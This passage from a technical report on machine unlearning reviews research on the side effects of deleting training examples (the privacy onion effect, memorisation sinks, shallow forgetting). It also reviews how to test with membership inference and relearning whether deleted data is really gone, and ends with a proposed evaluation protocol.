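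A larger obstacle is that the researchers tuned each step to match the accuracy of a network they had already retrained. A developer with such a network would not need unlearning. Without one, it is harder to know when to stop, and the results would probably be worse. RUM also needs several rounds of fine-tuning if it uses fine-tuning for every group.

### Deleting one example can expose another

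Even perfect deletion can have a side effect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained many small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured how easily a membership inference attack could identify each training image. They then removed the 5,000 images that were easiest to identify and trained new networks from scratch on subsets of the other 45,000.

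At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the attack detected 1.5 per cent of all training images but only 0.1 per cent of the 45,000 safer ones. Removing the 5,000 most exposed images raised the detection rate for those same 45,000 to 0.6 per cent, leaving some of them newly exposed.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The scores from two independent groups of 100,000 networks had a correlation of 0.9998, which rules out chance. Adding 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 did not restore the protection, so the cause was not that the deletion freed capacity for memorising other images.

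The effect was mostly local. For ten images that became much more exposed, removing 25 carefully chosen images caused more than half of the increase in exposure that followed removing all 5,000. In one case, removing ten images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66 to 81 per cent.

The confidence gap helps explain this. Suppose the training set contains two photographs of the rare breed. A control model trained without the first but with the second might give the first a confidence of 0.70. If the full network gives it 0.95, the gap is 0.25. Then the owner of the second photograph has it deleted, and the developer retrains. The new control model, trained on neither photograph, gives the first a confidence of 0.30, so the gap grows to 0.65 even if the retrained network's confidence is still 0.95. Borkar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed email addresses and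 retrained, and the new model produced other addresses.

Deleting some examples could make similar ones detectable, even if a membership inference test cannot detect them today. A developer who ignores a deletion request because the example seems safe may therefore leave data in the model that later becomes detectable. Carlini and colleagues also warn that an attacker could deliberately request deletions that expose someone else's data.

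### Confining memories to removable parts

A developer could instead train a network so that its memories are easy to remove later. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested how well existing methods can find and switch off the neurons that store a memorised text. They trained a small language model on 20,000 short stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In another version, the repeated text included random strings of tokens. Removing random strings did relatively little harm to the model's general language ability, but removing ordinary stories did more. They attribute this difference to the model memorising natural text partly with the same neurons that it uses for language in general.

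Restricting the gradients from repeated text and other text to separate neurons did not solve this. The model learned more slowly because it could not combine what it learned from both kinds of text. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated text still harmed the model, because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

Their alternative is a language-model version of the design that Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, which gave each image extra neurons. In the middle layer of each feed-forward block, 70 per cent of the neurons are active for all text. The rest form a pool of "memorisation sinks". Each document has an identifier that switches on the same 30 per cent of the pool whenever the document appears in training. Other documents change these neurons less often than the shared ones, so traces of the document can build up there. In the shared neurons, updates from other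 text interfere with any traces. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

In the small model, the loss on the repeated stories then rose from nearly zero to about 66 per cent of its level in a model that had not memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Switching off the sinks closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and that on new ones. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained on the repetitions, and better than models trained on each story only once.

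This shows that a model can benefit from repeated text without keeping all of its memory of the exact wording, but up to half of the loss gap may remain. The method also removes memories in general rather than one person's document. Each sink neuron serves many documents, so switching off the neurons for one would affect others. The developer must recognise copies of a document before training and give them the same identifier. The method tolerated inconsistent identifiers for 10 per cent of the repetitions but worked much less well at 50 per cent.

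Results also depend on how the design divides work among the extra neurons. Sakarvadia and colleagues applied the earlier design for image models to language models, and it prevented nearly all memorisation of the altered sequences. However, accuracy on number sequences fell from 97 to 42 per cent, and the model trained on Wikipedia became useless.

### When passive forgetting may be enough

A developer may discover partway through pretraining that an early batch contained four copies of a private document. If the aim is only to stop the model reproducing it, removing any remaining copies and continuing the run may be enough. When Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of benchmark questions into OLMo-7B's training data, most of the resulting gain in accuracy disappeared within about 4 per cent of the model's total pretraining. If the run had at least that much left, the forgetting would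 need no extra training. The developer would still need to test whether the model can reproduce the document, since private details may fade more slowly than benchmark questions.

A deletion request is harder to meet by further training if it arrives after the original training has finished. The learning rate has usually fallen close to zero by then, so a few more steps at that rate would change little. Raising the rate can overwrite the memory but may also reduce the model's general ability, as fine-tuning did on CIFAR-100. A document that appeared hundreds of times, or an unusual one that other text hardly interferes with, could survive even a long period of further training.

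Passive forgetting is also not enough when someone needs assurance that no detectable trace remains. Full retraining, or retraining every affected shard, gives that assurance for any kind of network. If the developer plans to train a new model from scratch soon, the exact deletion method that takes the least extra computation may be to leave the data out of that run and withdraw the old model when the new one is ready. The developer must also leave out near-copies, since they may contain the same personal details.

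## How to test whether a deleted example is gone

A developer who uses anything short of full retraining has to check that the deletion worked. The developer can run the deleted examples through the model and compare its confidence with that of a control model trained without them. Low confidence is the wrong target when the control model's confidence is high.

Take the typical cat and the rare-breed cat from the introduction, and suppose that a developer applies gradient ascent until the network's confidence on both is 0.10:

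| | Typical cat | Cat of a rare breed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Control model's confidence | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Confidence after unlearning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of detection before | 19% | 99% |
| Chance of detection after | Almost 100% | 53% |

The detection rates use the same assumptions as the earlier cat example, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and log-odds that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1. After unlearning, the attacker looks for unusually low confidence. The typical cat was nearly safe before the deletion, which exposed it because no ordinary network would be so unsure about such a cat. The rare breed became safer, but stopping at 0.30 would have protected it better.

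*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) therefore warns against simply minimising accuracy on the forget set.

### Accuracy on the forget set

Comparing an unlearned network's accuracy with a retrained network's is the easiest but weakest test. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, tested a method that sets a network's smallest weights to zero and then fine-tunes it on the retain set. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned network classified 57.5 per cent of the forget set correctly, close to the retrained network's 59.5 per cent. But on retained images that networks memorise strongly, it got only 45 per cent right, compared with 96 per cent for the retrained network, so the method had destroyed many memories that it should have kept.

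### One threshold for all examples

Many studies use a membership inference test with a single threshold, and take a result near chance (an AUC of 0.5) as a sign of successful deletion. But the result is only informative if the test could detect the examples before unlearning. Wei and colleagues ran a simple loss-based test on the largest Hubble model, using passages from little-read books. The AUC was 0.54 for passages with one copy in the training data, 0.73 for 16 copies and 1.0 for 256. For the single-copy passages, a result near 0.5 after unlearning would not be evidence of deletion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, had the same problem with a test of this kind on private records, where the AUC was 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards.

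The test can also fail a model that was not trained on the deleted examples. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two small language models on documents from two benchmarks, then repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set, the documents to be deleted. A valid test should give about 0.5 on these retrained models. On one benchmark, BookMIA, it gave 0.122 for one model and 0.257 for the other.

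The choice of comparison texts probably caused this, because the forget set came from books that were likely to be in the models' original pretraining data and the comparison texts came from books that were not. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the second model's comparison texts with unused ones from the same source as the forget set, the AUC moved to 0.523. They did not repeat this check on the first model.

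### A separate test for each example

A stronger test takes account of how confident models are about each example without training on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built one called U-LiRA. For each image, they collect the log-odds from many models that trained on the image and then unlearned it, and from many that never trained on it. They fit a normal distribution to each group. If the model under test has log-odds $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the image is

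$$p = \frac{N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)+N(o;\mu_c,\sigma_c^2)}$$

Here $N$ is the normal density, and the subscripts $u$ and $c$ stand for the unlearned and control models. The test can detect confidence that is too low as well as too high, because it accounts for how unlearning affects each image.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From each network they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, all from one class, which gave 10,240 models. They used half of these models to calibrate the test, with 128 models of each kind for every image, and the other half as targets.

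Without unlearning, U-LiRA and a test that applies one rule to all images were both right more than 78 per cent of the time. After unlearning with the best methods, including SCRUB, the single rule was right less than 55 per cent of the time. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the single rule, so if the single rule were right 54 per cent of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58 to 62 per cent.

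Both tests rank the unlearning methods in much the same order, so the one that needs less compute may be good enough for choosing between methods. However, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) compared two methods and found that the choice of test could change which one ranked higher.

Every method left some deleted images easier to identify than before. Some retained images also became easier to identify, including nearly 70 per cent of those in the tested class with NegGrad+, perhaps because that method trains on them further. The risk grows if someone can query the model both before and after a deletion, as a person checking their own request might. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model's confidence tends to stay steady on retained images but shift more on images it never trained on,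 which helps an attacker tell them apart.

Test results also depend on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 100 models on the same image and then made them unlearn it, varying only the order of the data. U-LiRA usually gave a very high probability that these models had trained on the image, but it was wrong about ten of them. A developer who tests only one model could therefore conclude by chance that the image is gone when it isn't.

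Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts with answers and 300 invented ones, which contained random strings, private details or false statements. They tried to make the model unlearn one of these groups, either by gradient ascent or by continued training on the rest. For private details and false statements, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80 per cent. With continued training, the random strings were hardest to detect after two epochs. By the tenth, they were as easy to detect as at the start because the model's loss on them had become abnormally high.

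This reversal may not come from a trace of the strings. The ten extra epochs might have raised the loss on any random string, and the control models had not gone through them. A fair control for passive forgetting needs the same further training as the model being tested.

Stopping unlearning at the right moment for each example was also difficult. Hayes and colleagues tried dropping a string from unlearning once its log probability fell to the control models' average. The log probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling because unlearning the others affected them too, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75 per cent of the time.

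### Attacking the most exposed examples

Hayes and colleagues chose their forget sets at random within a class, and most images in a random set are hard to identify even before unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues instead used an ordinary membership inference test to pick images at two extremes, "vulnerable" ones that the test identified easily and "protected" ones that it did not. They then attacked the unlearned networks with their own per-example test, RULI, which they calibrated on 90 models.

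RULI's privacy test compares models that unlearned an image with models that never trained on it but unlearned other images. Both groups have gone through unlearning, so the general damage it causes should not be mistaken for a trace of the image. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set. The last column is the share of deleted images detected at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

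| Forget set | Images attacked | AUC | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.560 | 7% |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | 0.608 | 6% |
| Vulnerable and protected | Protected | 0.521 | 0% |
| Vulnerable and protected | Vulnerable | 0.762 | 22.75% |

The vulnerable images were most exposed when the developer deleted them with protected ones, as would happen with most real requests. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because unlearning averages the gradient over a batch, which makes the update too weak for the images that need it most, but they did not test this. With SCRUB, detection rose less, from 3 per cent for random images to 8.5 per cent for vulnerable ones in a mixed set. These rates come from single runs with at most a few hundred images in each group, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is only a few images.

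Even with a detection rate of 22.75 per cent, an attacker could not reliably pick deleted records out of a large collection. Gulati and Wunder point out that when deleted records are rare, most flags are wrong. With 100 deleted records among 10,000 others, an attack with this detection rate and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag about 23 deleted records and 100 others, so fewer than one flag in five would be right.

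RULI also tests how closely unlearning matches retraining, by comparing the unlearned models with models that have had no unlearning. This test and the privacy test can give different results. After the method that removes small weights, the privacy test was right 54 per cent of the time and the comparison with retraining 81 per cent. Someone who has only the unlearned network therefore learns little about the deleted images, even though the network clearly differs from a retrained one. Removing so many weights probably changes the network's output on all images, so the 81 per cent figure need not reflect a trace of the deleted ones.

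### Comparing whole distributions

U-LiRA assumes that the log-odds follow a normal distribution, but unlearning can split them into two clusters. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) avoids that assumption. It takes 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, sorts their margins on each example into 20 bins, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a test that needs less computation, comparing all the class probabilities from one unlearned model with those from one retrained model. This detects shifts among the wrong classes, which accuracy does not, but because it uses only one model of each kind, it also detects chance differences between training runs.

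The most demanding test checks unlearning against its formal definition. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) compute a lower bound on $\epsilon$, which limits how much more likely any result can be after unlearning than after retraining. They set aside a pool of candidate batches, train on a random half of them, unlearn that half, and try to guess from the final model which half it was. They repeat this many times, and if their guesses are often correct, $\epsilon$ must be large.

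With ten candidate batches, for instance, there are 252 possible halves. If the method satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0$, the chance of naming the right half is at most

$$\frac{e^{2\epsilon}}{e^{2\epsilon}+251}$$

An auditor who is right half the time has therefore shown that $\epsilon$ is at least 2.8, leaving aside sampling error.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues found very small bounds on $\epsilon$ for two methods with proven guarantees. For methods without such guarantees, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. At $\epsilon = 50$, the definition allows a result to be $10^{21}$ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, which is no protection. The auditor in these tests knows the starting weights and the order of the data, which few real attackers would know. The test can refute a claim of deletion but can't confirm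 one, because a small bound may mean that the auditor guessed badly.

### Text that returns after further training

All these tests examine the model as it stands. For language models, researchers also fine-tune the unlearned model briefly on other text and check whether the deleted text comes back.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They applied unlearning to ten of the authors until the model no longer gave their full names. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the same ten authors, and the other covered the full names of different authors, using the same sentence form.

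Fine-tuning on the questions with the same form brought back more of the deleted names than fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors, whichever unlearning method the researchers used. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions with the same form restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they can contain the name itself. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but fine-tuning on the questions with the same form could bring them all back.

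An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), had found that training on text about a related topic restores the most deleted knowledge. Yoon and colleagues attribute this largely to differences in the size of the text sets, since larger sets gave the model more updates. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best result at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter facts, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about the books.

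The questions about other people did not contain the name, so the weights must still have held it, and unlearning had only suppressed it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning may make all answers containing the deleted knowledge less likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. Training that makes such answers likely again would then bring back the right one.

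Chen and colleagues measured how much of this recovery would have happened anyway. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on news articles and emails from the company Enron and asked it for people's private details, such as email addresses. They applied 19 unlearning methods to a fifth of the private records, then fine-tuned each model on 50 examples. The table shows the share of details the model gave correctly. NPO is a variant of gradient ascent that limits how far it pushes the model, and RMU changes the model's internal representations.

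| Model | Asked directly | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0% | 18.3% |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% |

The retrained model reached 13 per cent, presumably because it could guess some details, such as addresses that follow a common pattern. Against this control, NPO had closed only about 8 per cent of the difference. RMU came much closer, but the model's score on questions about the news fell from 27 to 8. Gradient ascent and RMU had ten epochs of recovery training, while the retrained model had three, so only NPO's figure is strictly comparable.

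Chen and colleagues call this "shallow forgetting". Most methods had mainly changed the last layers and left the middle ones largely intact. The models also stopped giving direct answers about the four fifths of the records that nobody had tried to unlearn, and fine-tuning restored those answers just as well. The models had apparently become less likely to answer such questions in general. For gradient ascent, the similarity between a record's gradient and those of the targeted records predicted well how far the record's probability fell (a correlation of 0.73), but the people's email contacts with one another did not predict it.

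The private records in that study came from fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on pretraining data, where they knew how many copies of each text there were. They took the Hubble model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens and tried to delete half of the book passages and biographies that had 256 copies, while keeping the other half. The goal was for the model to perform on the deleted half like its counterpart, which had never trained on any of these texts.

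None of the three methods tested reached this target at any setting. All of them weakened the model's memory of the deleted texts, but they also weakened its memory of the texts it should have kept and worsened its performance on similar texts it had never trained on. Explicitly setting the methods to preserve the other half did not solve the problem. Differences in repetition cannot explain the failure, because every text in both halves had the same number of copies.

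### A protocol for a removed example

Testing whether a network has forgotten a removed example requires training runs that differ only in whether they included it. An efficient way to do this is to include a random half of the test examples in each run for a fixed number of steps, then remove them all and continue every run with the same remaining data and learning-rate schedule. Each run is then a control for the examples it didn't include. With 60 runs, each example is included in about 30 and left out of about 30. Choosing the halves at random also balances out the effects that the test examples have on one another. If the developer also uses an unlearning method, it should be applied to the control models too, but with other examples as the ones to unlearn. Comparing the results with a few fully retrained models will show how the method affects the network in general.

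The test examples should include typical, rare and mislabelled ones, some of them repeated a known number of times. Researchers should choose them using training runs separate from those used in the test, because examples that look extreme in one set of runs do so partly by chance. They should delete the rare and mislabelled examples together with ordinary ones, as in RULI's hardest setting. They should also keep some similar examples in training to check whether the deletion harms the model's performance on them.

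The main measure is the confidence gap in log-odds for each example, together with the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. Before relying on the test, researchers should confirm that it detects the repeated examples right after removal and that it finds no difference between two groups of control models. For an unlearning method, Gulati and Wunder add a measure of whether the change was aimed at the right examples:

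$$\text{shift}(P) = \frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P)-L_{\text{original}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(F)-L_{\text{original}}(F)}$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $F$ the forget set and $P$ either the forget set or the retain set. They require at least 0.5 on the forget set and at most 0.2 in either direction on the retain set. Suppose retraining raises the loss on the forget set from 2.0 to 2.4. A method that raises it to 2.3 scores 0.75, and if it also raises the retain set's loss by 0.04, it scores 0.1 there, so it passes. Every run must pass this check, a membership test and a limit on the loss of general performance. On the one benchmark and model where they applied the full procedure, none of the three methods they tried passed at any setting.

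Testing should begin when the example is removed and continue at doubling intervals, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps. Judging by the earlier experiments, traces of repeated images may take more than 50,000 steps to fade, and traces of text may take about 100 further tokens per parameter. The learning rate has to stay at a normal working level throughout, or the curve may be flat only because the network has stopped changing.

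More runs let the test rule out smaller gaps. With 30 runs of each kind and a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the test cannot distinguish a gap of less than about 0.5 in log-odds from zero. A gap of 0.5 would let an attack with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate detect the example about 3 per cent of the time.

When a language model is too large to train repeatedly, the practical alternative is the paired insertion that Banaei and colleagues used. It can show that the model's memory of a group of documents has faded on average, but not that its memory of any particular document has.

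The last step is a relearning test, which researchers run on copies of the models because it changes them. They fine-tune the models that once trained on the example, along with the control models, on the same harmless data for the same number of steps, and check for the example at every step. If it returns sooner or more strongly in the models that once trained on it, their weights still hold part of it, even if earlier tests did not detect it.
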